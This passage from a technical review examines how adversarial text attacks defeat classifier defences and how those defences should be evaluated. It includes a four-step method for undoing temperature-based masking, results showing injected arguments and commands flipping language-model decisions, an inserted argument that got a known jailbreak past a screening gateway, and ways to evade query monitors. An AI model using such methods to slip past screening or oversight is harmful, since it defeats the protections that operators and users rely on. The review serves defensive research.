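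Researchers responded by testing their own defences with adaptive attacks, and by 2020 nearly all new papers did so. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen recent defences and got around all of them, in most cases removing the entire benefit. The developers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply. A common mistake had been to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers, but no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive testing can't be automated, so a benchmark with fixed attacks can't replace it.

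These failure rates may not apply to text. A word can't change by a tiny amount as a pixel can, so a text attacker has fewer options at each step and usually follows confidence scores instead of gradients. But the mechanism is the same. SAFER's vote counting hid the attacker's signal much as rounding hides a gradient, and the adversarial examples presumably still existed.

Athalye and colleagues list signs that a defence has disrupted an attack's search without making the classifier resistant. One is that an attacker with less information does better than one with more. Another is that random changes succeed where a directed search failed. The defence Sample Shielding showed the first sign when the TextFooler attack did better without information about the defence than with it.

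### What a fair test of an added layer includes

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* applies an old rule from cryptography to classifiers, which is that a test should assume the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep something secret only if it is easy to replace and queries can't reveal it. Random numbers generated afresh for each text meet both conditions, but a fixed list of secret synonyms probably doesn't, since an attacker could work out parts of it by trying words.

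When a defence includes a detector, an attack succeeds only if the classifier gets the text wrong and the detector lets it through, so the attack has to search for both at once. The test should also report how many clean texts the detector rejects at each threshold, because a detector could stop every attack by rejecting every text. Detectors that examine internal features, such as RDE, also need to be tested against an attack that Tramèr and colleagues found gets past many image detectors. The attacker chooses an ordinary input from another class and alters the attacked input until its internal features match. This must be harder with text, because the attacker can't adjust the features smoothly, but only an experiment would show how much harder.

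Testers should attack a repair program and its classifier together, letting the attacker see the label that comes out after the repair. This test may still overstate the defence's strength, because a rewriter can respond to a one-word edit by changing several other words, which makes the scores erratic. In a second test, adapted from the remedy for rounded pixels, the attacker ranks the words using the classifier alone, where the scores are smooth, and checks each finished candidate against the full system. If this works better than the direct attack, the repair was partly hiding the signal that guides the attacker. Testers should also confirm that the attack works on the classifier without the repair, since an attack that fails there too is no evidence that the defence works.

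When a defence classifies by a vote over random copies of the text, the attacker has to average out the randomness. If each query uses 25 copies and the correct label wins about 60 per cent of them, that share varies randomly by about 10 points between queries, so the attacker cannot reliably detect a replacement that lowers it by 5 points. Averaging 16 repeats of the query reduces the variation to about 2.5 points. In the test by Moon and colleagues, using more copies per query made attacks on random masking more successful. For a fair test, the evaluator should increase the number of repeats until the success rate stops rising, then judge each finished text on fresh random copies. The test should also include an attack with the random numbers held fixed, which ought to succeed. If it fails, the attack itself may be faulty.

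Many published tests of voting defences do not go this far. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) retrained BERT on texts with random synonyms. They then classified eight copies of each incoming text, with 40 per cent of the words replaced, and added up the scores. On AG News, TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0 to 52.4 per cent with the retraining and to 3.9 per cent with both steps. But they ran TextFooler only against the retrained network, and tested the voting step on the adversarial texts it had already produced. The first 33 points of the drop were therefore measured under a live attack and the other 48 on a fixed set of texts. They acknowledge that the whole system has not been tested live, but expect that it would still be hard to attack. Live results for RS&V, which also replaces words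 at random, give some support to this expectation, though RS&V was tested only against standard attacks.

### Extreme confidence that looks like robustness

A classifier can disrupt an attacker's signal without any added layer. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, produced this effect by changing a single number.

A classifier divides its raw scores by a number called the temperature, T, which is normally 1. Suppose one of two labels has a raw score 4 higher than the other, and deleting a word cuts this lead to 3. At T = 1, confidence falls from 98.2 to 95.3 per cent, and the attacker learns that the word matters. At T = 0.1, the leads become 40 and 30, which both give a confidence so close to 100 per cent that a computer working to seven digits stores the same number for each. The attacker sees no change, although the classifier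 gives every text the same label as it did at T = 1.

Raina and colleagues tested this on short film reviews with DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT. Lowering the temperature can't make any text safer, but it raised average confidence from 97.1 to 99.98 per cent and accuracy under TextFooler from 17.8 to 54.4 per cent, a gain of 37 points by the usual measure.

An attacker can remove the effect in four steps:

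1. Submit some clean texts with known labels and record the raw scores.
2. Find the temperature at which the confidences best match how often the classifier is right.
3. Run the attack on a copy whose scores are divided by that temperature.
4. Submit the finished texts to the original classifier.

Dividing all the scores by the same positive number does not change which label scores highest, so a text that fools the copy also fools the original. The table gives accuracy under attack before and after the correction.

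| Network | Clean | TextFooler: before | TextFooler: after | PWWS: before | PWWS: after | DeepWordBug: before | DeepWordBug: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 17.8% | – | 20.4% | – | 20.1% | – |
| Ordinary, with lowered temperature | 89.0% | 54.4% | 17.8% | 59.3% | 20.5% | 65.6% | 21.6% |
| DDi-AT | 87.9% | 56.5% | 18.4% | 61.1% | 23.1% | 66.7% | 22.9% |
| PGD with normalised gradients | 88.6% | 58.0% | 17.7% | 64.5% | 25.2% | 67.0% | 25.7% |

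The last two rows are the worrying ones because nobody set out to inflate the confidence, and a researcher could have published either result in good faith as a large gain. DDi-AT is a form of adversarial training from image research. Raina and colleagues traced its extreme confidence to a step that rescales the gradient during training, and adding that step to PGD had the same effect.

Very low confidence also weakens an attack, though less strongly. With the temperature so high that every confidence was almost exactly 50 per cent, accuracy under DeepWordBug rose from 20.1 to 32.2 per cent. The correction above did little to restore the attack, but searching directly for the temperature at which the attack works best brought accuracy down to 22.0 per cent.

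The correction needs raw scores, or probabilities with enough digits to recover them, so a service could block it by rounding its confidence to the nearest per cent. Raina and colleagues also tried reusing adversarial examples made for the ordinary network. These lowered DDi-AT's accuracy, but not to the ordinary network's level. The illusion can therefore slow a real attacker who has limited access, which helps a service but doesn't make the classifier more robust.

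They then found that training at a temperature of 200 gives a gain that remains after the correction. Corrected accuracy rose from 18.8 to 26.8 per cent under TextFooler, from 21.4 to 31.5 under PWWS and from 21.1 to 35.2 under DeepWordBug, relative to a network trained with the same gradient rescaling at the normal temperature. Clean accuracy fell by 1 point.

Wang and Lin's temperature scaling, TTSO, raised RoBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler from 7.8 to 45.6 per cent on film-review sentences. That gain of 38 points is about as large as the illusory gain described above and nearly five times the corrected one. The networks, temperatures and datasets differ, so the comparison proves nothing about TTSO. But until somebody repeats the TTSO test with corrected temperatures, it would be rash to count the whole gain as robustness.

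### Do the altered texts keep their meaning?

The result depends on what counts as a successful attack, as well as on what the attacker knows. Attacks may be credited with too many successes. Jin and colleagues say that TextFooler preserves meaning, grammar and the label a human would give, but two later groups disagree.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked people to rate their agreement that the changes preserved a passage's meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Passages altered by TextFooler averaged 3.28, between "not sure" and "agree". One of them changed "riveting" to "baffling" and a "romantic ride" to a "sappy motorbike". In half the cases, a grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original. When judges saw real and altered film-review sentences in random order, they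 told them apart 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Morris and colleagues then tightened the rules until people agreed on average that the meaning survived. They raised the minimum similarity between an original word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, raised the minimum for whole sentences to 0.98 and rejected any text with new grammatical errors. The resulting attack, TF-adjusted, is one of those used to test RTD-Guard. Against undefended BERT, the success rate fell from TextFooler's 85.0 per cent to 13.9 per cent on IMDB, and from 93.2 to 5.3 per cent on Yelp. The minimum for word similarity had the largest effect, and without it success on IMDB rose to 87.1 per cent.

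On short film reviews under the strict rules, replacing the greedy search with a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates whole sets of replacements, raised the attack's success rate only from 10.6 to 12.0 per cent. The average number of queries rose from 27 to 4,432.

The same study casts doubt on an early defence result. Morris and colleagues retrained BERT on 7,382 TextFooler examples made from short film reviews, attacked it again and found no significant change in robustness, averaged over five random seeds. Jin and colleagues had reported a rise from 11.5 to 18.7 per cent with this kind of retraining. That rise of about 7 points is smaller than the difference Si and colleagues got by changing only the seed.

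Hauser and colleagues go further and estimate that between 96 and 99 per cent of successful attacks on BERT don't preserve meaning. They took 100 single replacements from each of four attacks, showed each with a few words of context to ten people, and asked whether the change kept the meaning. Only 24 per cent of TextFooler's replacements got an average above "somewhat agree", and 3 per cent of BAE's. They then assumed that an attack is valid only if every replacement in it is. If a share v of replacements is valid and p(i) is the share of attacks that change i words, the share of valid attacks is

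p(1)v + p(2)v² + p(3)v³ + …

When v is 0.24, an attack that changes one word is valid 24 per cent of the time, one that changes two words 6 per cent, and one that changes three about 1 per cent. Most attacks change more words than that, so about 4 per cent of TextFooler's attacks are valid overall.

They also found what looks like a mistake in TextFooler. The program checks each new version of a text for similarity against the previous version, not the original, so the text can change a lot in small steps. Comparing each version with the original instead, at the same minimum similarity, cut the attack's success rate on AG News from 85.0 to 25.0 per cent. Undefended BERT's accuracy under attack rose from about 14 to 71 per cent, higher than any defence reached in the 2021 benchmark. Li and colleagues describe their similarity limit as a comparison with the original, yet TextFooler still cut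 their BERT's accuracy to 19.1 per cent. Their code may have kept TextFooler's comparison with the previous version, though other differences in the set-up could also explain the gap.

People who build attacks can fairly object to the figure of 96 to 99 per cent, because an adversarial example has to keep its correct label, which is a weaker demand than keeping the meaning of every word. "A sappy motorbike" is nonsense, but a reader may still see whether the reviewer liked the film. Attacks did much better when researchers asked people to label the altered texts. Between 51 and 92 per cent of the texts kept their label in the studies of TextFooler, BAE and the TCAB collection. Strict limits also exclude good attacks. Hauser and colleagues themselves object that the thresholds in TF-adjusted rule out replacements that their own judges accepted. Grammar also doesn't matter to a spammer as long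 as the customer understands the offer.

The critics can answer that people who label a long text may not notice the few words that changed. But the critics' own judges also made mistakes. In a first trial, many of the people Hauser and colleagues hired agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning, and the researchers had to add a note to the instructions. The label studies seem the better guide for classification, since they measure what the definition requires. Even by their results, between a tenth and a half of the successful attacks are in doubt, depending on the attack and the task.

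The limits set on an attack affect a defence's gain in percentage points far more than its proportional gain. With no limit on sentence similarity, retraining on random synonyms lowered TextFooler's success rate on AG News from 88.8 to 55.6 per cent, a gain of 33 points. With strict limits on words and sentences, it lowered the rate from 7.5 to 4.5 per cent, a gain of 3 points. In both cases, the success rate fell by about two-fifths.

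The smaller gain matters when a defence lowers accuracy on clean text. Under the strict limits, a perfect defence could recover only about 7 points of accuracy. If it lost 2.8 points on clean news items, as RanMASK did, it would improve overall accuracy only when at least 28 per cent of incoming texts were adversarial. Under the benchmark's looser rules, the corresponding share for RanMASK itself was 13 per cent.

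### What a reported gain has to state

- The classifier, the dataset, the number of texts attacked and the number of training runs.
- Clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, each with and without the defence, as shares of all the test texts.
- The attack's limits on changed words, replacements, queries and similarity, and which text the similarity check uses for comparison.
- Whether the attacker worked on the defended system or on the bare classifier, and what it knew about the defence.
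- What the attacker saw (labels, votes or scores), and whether the tester corrected the temperature.
- Whether the defender had the attacker's synonyms or trained on examples from the same attack.
- The share of texts that survived every attack in the test.
- The share of successful attacks whose correct label people confirmed.

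## What an incomplete defence leaves open

In the 2021 benchmark, TextFooler succeeded on about 80 per cent of the AG News items that undefended BERT had labelled correctly. With FreeLB++, the best defence in that test, it succeeded on about 46 per cent. The value of this gain depends on whether an attacker can reuse a success. If 1,000 people each try once to get an abusive comment past a forum's filter, the defence stops about 340 more of them at these rates. A spammer needs only one wording that gets through and can then send it to a million addresses, so the defence adds little more than a few tries to the spammer's work.

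### Ten tries at 10 per cent

Suppose that 10 per cent of attacks succeed and that the result of one try has no bearing on the next. All ten of ten tries then fail with a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, which leaves a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. For a success rate p and k tries, the chance is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Success rate per try | 5 tries | 10 tries | 20 tries | 50 tries |
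|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% | 99% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% | 92% |
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% | 39% |

To keep the risk over ten tries at 10 per cent, the defender has to cut the success rate of a single try to about 1 per cent.

Real attempts are not independent, so a figure that assumes they are can be too high or too low. Similar attempts tend to fail together, which makes the true figure lower. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) gives the extreme case of computer worms, whose copies typically all fail if one does.

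The figure is also lower when some texts are easier to attack than others. Suppose that attacks succeed 19 per cent of the time on half of the texts and 1 per cent of the time on the other half, which still averages 10 per cent. After ten tries on each text, the attacker has succeeded on 88 per cent of the first half and 10 per cent of the second, or 49 per cent overall instead of 65. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in repeated attempts to jailbreak language models with 159 harmful requests. For each request, the chance that every attempt fails shrank exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average of that chance over all requests shrank much more slowly, because a small number of requests had a tiny chance of success on each attempt.

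A spammer with ten different advertisements does not have to depend on one text that may resist every attack. One try on each of ten randomly chosen texts brings the chance of at least one success back to 65 per cent.

An attacker who sees the result of each try can improve the next one, which raises the success rate. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JevAdvBench*, measured the combined effect of this learning and of some questions being harder to attack than others. They tested Jev, a language model that answers a set question with a probability, an option or a level instead of text. Another language model proposed the edits and saw how Jev responded. A single proposal turned 13.1 per cent of correct decisions into wrong ones. Searches that ended within 24 queries reached 29.0 per cent, and the full search, with a budget of up to 1,024 queries, reached 43.2 per cent. If each query had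 an independent 13.1 per cent chance of success, 24 queries would have reached 97 per cent. The attacker's learning was evidently too weak to make up for the questions on which Jev's decision was hard to change.

### Which edits each defence covers

An attacker who keeps failing can also switch to another kind of edit. In the table, "built" means the designers aimed the defence at that kind of edit, and "tested" means somebody attacked the defence with such edits. A dash means no experiment described so far covers that combination.

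| Defence | Characters | Synonyms | Inserted words | Paraphrase | Added sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling correction | built, tested | tested | – | – | – |
| Robust Encodings | built, tested | – | – | – | – |
| DISP | built, tested | built, tested | – | – | – |
| FGWS, WDR, RDE, RTD-Guard | – | built, tested | – | – | – |
| TextShield | – | built, tested | – | – | – |
| ATINTER | tested | built, tested | – | – | – |
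| Sample Shielding | tested | tested | – | – | – |
| RS&V, LRSM | – | built, tested | – | – | – |
| Interval bounds | built, tested | built, tested | – | – | – |
| GBM, S-GBT | – | built, tested | – | – | – |
| SAFER | tested | built, tested | – | – | – |
| RanMASK | built, tested | built, tested | – | – | – |
| Text-CRS | – | built, tested | built, tested | – | – |
| FreeLB++, TTSO | tested | tested | – | – | – |
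| Retraining on Bangla paraphrases | – | tested | – | built, tested | – |
| Retraining in rounds on added strings | – | – | built, tested | – | – |
| Retraining spam filters on good words | – | – | built, tested | – | – |

Nearly every defence has been tested against synonyms. Two papers, one by Bouri and Saoud and the other by Bouri and colleagues, limit their claims to word substitution in their titles. Only the Bangla study covers paraphrases. The last column is empty, although researchers were already attacking question-answering systems with added sentences in 2017. The nearest result is the protection that rerankers gained from training on inserted content.

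A "tested" cell doesn't mean that the defence worked. The spelling checker, for example, did little against synonyms.

### Why two layers gain less than their sum

One way to fill the gaps is to run several defences one after another. In Zhou and colleagues' test of DISP, when the attack deleted a letter, a spelling checker raised BERT's accuracy by 16.5 points and DISP raised it by 17.4. Together they raised it by 21.4 points, less than the 33.9 points their separate gains add up to. The attack had lowered accuracy by only 26.9 points, so the two gains had to overlap.

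A second layer of defence helps most when it catches the attacks that the first misses. If two layers each miss 10 per cent of attacks and their misses are unrelated, only 1 per cent pass both, and the chance of at least one success in ten tries drops from 65 to about 10 per cent. If both layers miss the same attacks, 10 per cent still pass. RDE and WDR, for example, both do worst on very short texts, so combining them would probably help least on those texts.

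Lohn works out how much depends on what the attacker can learn. With n independent layers, each of which fails with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attacks gets through is

1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ.

In this model, a few more layers can offset a very large increase in the number of attacks. In a second model, an attacker who has beaten a layer once can beat it every time, so the expected number of failures before the attacker beats all n layers is n(1 − p)/p. At p = 0.1, adding a second layer raises the expected failures from 9 to 99 in the first model, but only from 9 to 18 in the second. Both models describe attacks on computer networks. Attacks on text classifiers probably fall between the two, because a single text has to get past both layers and an edit that fools one may trigger the other.

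Experiments on images support the pessimistic view, at least for small combinations. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked three combined defences, two of them made of parts designed to work together. An adaptive attacker beat all three with small changes to the input. *ATHENA* (2020) reports that a set of two or three input transformations rarely works against every attacker, but argues that many diverse ones can complement each other. Its system trains a separate classifier for each transformation, so diversity requires a lot of computation.

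Each layer also makes mistakes on clean text. If three detectors each flag 10 per cent of clean texts independently and the system acts on any flag, it will act on 27 per cent of clean texts. To keep the total at 10 per cent, the owner has to lower each detector's false alarm rate to about 3.5 per cent, which means it catches fewer attacks. Requiring all three to agree reduces false alarms to 0.1 per cent, but three detectors that each catch 90 per cent of attacks would then catch only 73 per cent together. Each layer also adds delay. Going by speeds from separate tests, RTD-Guard, ATINTER and LRSM in sequence would take about 140 milliseconds per news item, compared with less than 4 for BERT alone.

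### When a language model does the classifying

In 2019, Jin and colleagues cut the accuracy of almost all the models they attacked to below 10 per cent while changing fewer than a fifth of the words. The results for Jev look very different. Hu and colleagues wrote or adapted 862 questions in areas such as customer support and content moderation, and attacked only those that Jev answered correctly. Other language models reviewed the altered inputs, and the researchers discarded any whose correct answer seemed to have changed. When the researchers resubmitted the same questions unaltered, Jev answered 0.17 per cent of them incorrectly.

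| Change to the input | Correct decisions flipped | Median queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| Options reordered | 2.4% | 24 |
| One passage paraphrased | 8.0% | 18 |
| Synonyms | 9.1% | 109 |
| Characters | 24.1% | 578 |
| Third party's opinion added | 57.5% | 24 |
| Irrelevant background added | 67.4% | 24 |
| Flawed argument added | 77.2% | 24 |
| Command to change the task added | 92.0% | 24 |

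The strongest attacks here add sentences, a kind of edit that the table of defences does not cover. Adding a flawed argument for a wrong answer worked nearly as well as adding an outright command, and a filter that looks for commands would not be designed to catch it. The same altered inputs, sent without any further search, flipped 34.0 to 51.7 per cent of the correct decisions of eight other models. Hu and colleagues also tried one of the added arguments on a gateway that uses Jev to screen requests. The gateway had rejected a known jailbreak in all three trials, but let it through in all three when the argument was inserted.

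The figure for synonyms is low largely because of the review, without which it would have been 27.5 per cent. Older attack results seldom had such a check, so the contrast with TextFooler is smaller than it looks. The review is itself uncertain, because its first stage agreed with another language model's labels on only 75 per cent of a sample of 52 altered inputs. If every discarded input counted as a failed attack, the overall success rate would fall from 46.3 to 32.3 per cent.

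Jev's resistance to wording edits also depends on the task. In *DecisionRobust*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked the same version of Jev with several character, word and sentence attacks, and counted a failure if any attack on a text succeeded. Jev failed on 69.7 per cent of the samples, or 36.6 per cent when counting only failures where two other language models confirmed that the correct label was unchanged. When Jev chose between labels, the confirmed figure was 73.5 per cent for film-review sentences and 64.6 per cent for spam in text messages, but only 3.3 per cent for selecting a software function. Wording edits therefore remain a serious problem on the tasks that text classifiers traditionally handle. Resistance to one kind of attack also does not guarantee resistance to another. In a later test of 30 models, the one least affected by wording edits failed on 11.4 per cent of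 them, but gave the attacker's chosen answer to 55.3 per cent of inputs with added instructions.

Language models can also write the adversarial texts. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) tested such an attack on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, both released in 2024, which were used to classify spam, hate speech, toxic comments and false news. In up to eight rounds, language models analyse why the classifier chose its label, rewrite the text and check that the meaning is similar. The attack needs only the classifier's final label. Its success rate was between 47 and 97 per cent on GPT-4o and between 61 and 100 per cent on Llama-3-70B. An earlier method that uses fixed instructions to ask for typos, synonyms or paraphrases succeeded at most about 1 per cent of the time.

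Three defences did little against the rewritten texts. A filter for improbable wording, set to flag 1 per cent of clean texts, missed at least 91 per cent of the rewritten ones because they read naturally. A language model used as a detector missed at least 95 per cent and raised false alarms on 6 to 31 per cent of clean texts. Paraphrasing the input restored the correct label for 1 to 25 per cent of the rewritten texts. However, some of the attack's successes are doubtful. When Sultana and colleagues read the rewritten texts, they found spam that had lost its links and phone numbers, and hateful comments that had become less aggressive, which a classifier may be right to stop calling hateful.

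### Limiting queries

Most attacks need many queries, so the owner can limit how many each account may make. This works best against inefficient attacks. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2021) reduced the number of queries by 75 per cent on average compared with earlier attacks, and had a higher success rate under a limit. *BufferSearch* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2023) saved queries by reusing information from earlier ones, and reported results several times better than rival attacks when queries were limited. Against Jev, a limit of 50 queries would stop most of the successful character attacks but few of the successful arguments. A limit does not stop an attacker who prepares the text on a private copy of the classifier.

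The owner can also look for suspicious sequences of queries. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), which deals with images, describes a monitor that stores each user's recent queries and measures how similar they are. If they are too similar, the monitor reports an attack and the owner can ban the account. The ban may come after a random delay, so that the attacker can't tell which query triggered it. The threshold would flag 0.1 per cent of ordinary images.

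A text version of stateful detection seems feasible because successive queries in a greedy attack often differ by a single word, but people revising a draft also submit near-copies. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) points out that an attacker can hide the sequence among ordinary queries or spread it over several accounts.

Monitoring and query limits both work less well against attackers who need few queries. If each query has a 1 per cent chance of exposing the attacker, an attack with 357 queries, TextFooler's average for a news item, goes unnoticed 3 per cent of the time. An attack with a quarter as many queries goes unnoticed 41 per cent of the time, and one with 24 queries 79 per cent.

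### Declining to answer

A classifier can also abstain, which means that it declines uncertain inputs and leaves them to a person. Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022), in *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*, define the usual measures, which amount to:

- coverage = accepted inputs / all inputs
- accuracy on accepted inputs = accepted inputs labelled correctly / accepted inputs

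If a classifier accepts 800 of 1,000 texts and labels 760 of those correctly, its coverage is 80 per cent and its accuracy on accepted inputs is 95 per cent. Neither figure means much alone, since a classifier that accepted only its ten easiest texts might get all of them right.

The simplest rule accepts an input if the model's highest label probability is above a threshold. Varshney and colleagues compared it with rules that need more computation, such as averaging several runs with parts of the network switched off. On test sets designed to mislead BERT, the simple rule beat all the alternatives. Because these sets were fixed, the result doesn't show how the rule would perform against an attacker who aims for high confidence.

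Hu and colleagues tested a confidence threshold of 0.8 on questions that Jev had originally answered correctly with at least that much confidence. When they resubmitted the questions unaltered, coverage was 99.4 per cent and every accepted answer was correct. The table shows the results under attack. Its last column gives the share of all attacked inputs that Jev both accepted and got wrong.

| Change to the input | Coverage | Accuracy on accepted inputs | Accepted and wrong |
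|---|---|---|---|
| One passage paraphrased | 85.8% | 99.5% | 0.4% |
| Synonyms | 78.6% | 99.1% | 0.7% |
| Characters | 72.7% | 90.0% | 7.3% |
| Flawed argument added | 33.3% | 18.4% | 27.2% |
| Command to change the task added | 42.1% | 1.9% | 41.3% |
| All twelve methods | 58.7% | 76.5% | 13.8% |

Abstention removed nearly all the harm from synonyms and paraphrases, but when the attacker added an argument, most of the accepted answers were wrong. Raising the threshold to 0.99 helped, but across all the methods, coverage fell to just 37.7 per cent and 7.9 per cent of accepted answers were still wrong. The attack did not target the threshold, since it stopped once the answer was wrong by a small margin. An attacker who continued past that point would probably do better, as one did against RDE in Yoo and colleagues' tests.

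Attacks can target a classifier's confidence as well as its predictions. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) shows that small changes to an image can make a classifier far too confident or far too unsure while its accuracy stays the same. Asking a language model to state its confidence doesn't avoid the problem. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Obadinma and Zhu lowered the average stated confidence by up to 30 per cent with changes such as synonyms and typos, and often changed the answer as well. Most of the countermeasures they tried were ineffective or made the problem worse. Retraining may not help either. In *Evaluating Neural Machine Comprehension Model Robustness to Noisy Inputs and Adversarial Attacks* (2020), BERT was less confident when it was wrong, which is necessary for abstention to work. But among models retrained on altered texts,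 word edits caused more high-confidence errors than character edits or paraphrases did.

An attacker may also want the classifier to abstain, because every declined input takes up a reviewer's time. If 500 of 10,000 daily inputs are attacks, Jev's rates imply about 207 reviews for the attacks and 57 for the other 9,500 inputs. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) therefore counts abstention as a loss, and lets the loss depend on how much the attacker had to change. One version is

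(1 − r / ε)ᵗ,

where r is the size of the change, ε is the largest change allowed and t sets how quickly the loss falls. With t = 1, declining an input after a quarter of the allowed change costs 0.75, while declining one at the limit costs nothing. This seems sensible, since ordinary writers also make small changes such as typos.

*Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) proves that abstention trades robustness against performance on ordinary inputs, whatever rule decides which inputs to decline. Hu and colleagues' tests of other models show that this trade-off can differ widely between models under attack. Decider-4B accepted 78.5 per cent of attacked inputs at the 0.8 threshold, and gave accepted but wrong answers to a third of all attacked inputs. Kev-4B kept that share to 2.5 per cent, but left nearly half of the attacked inputs to a person.
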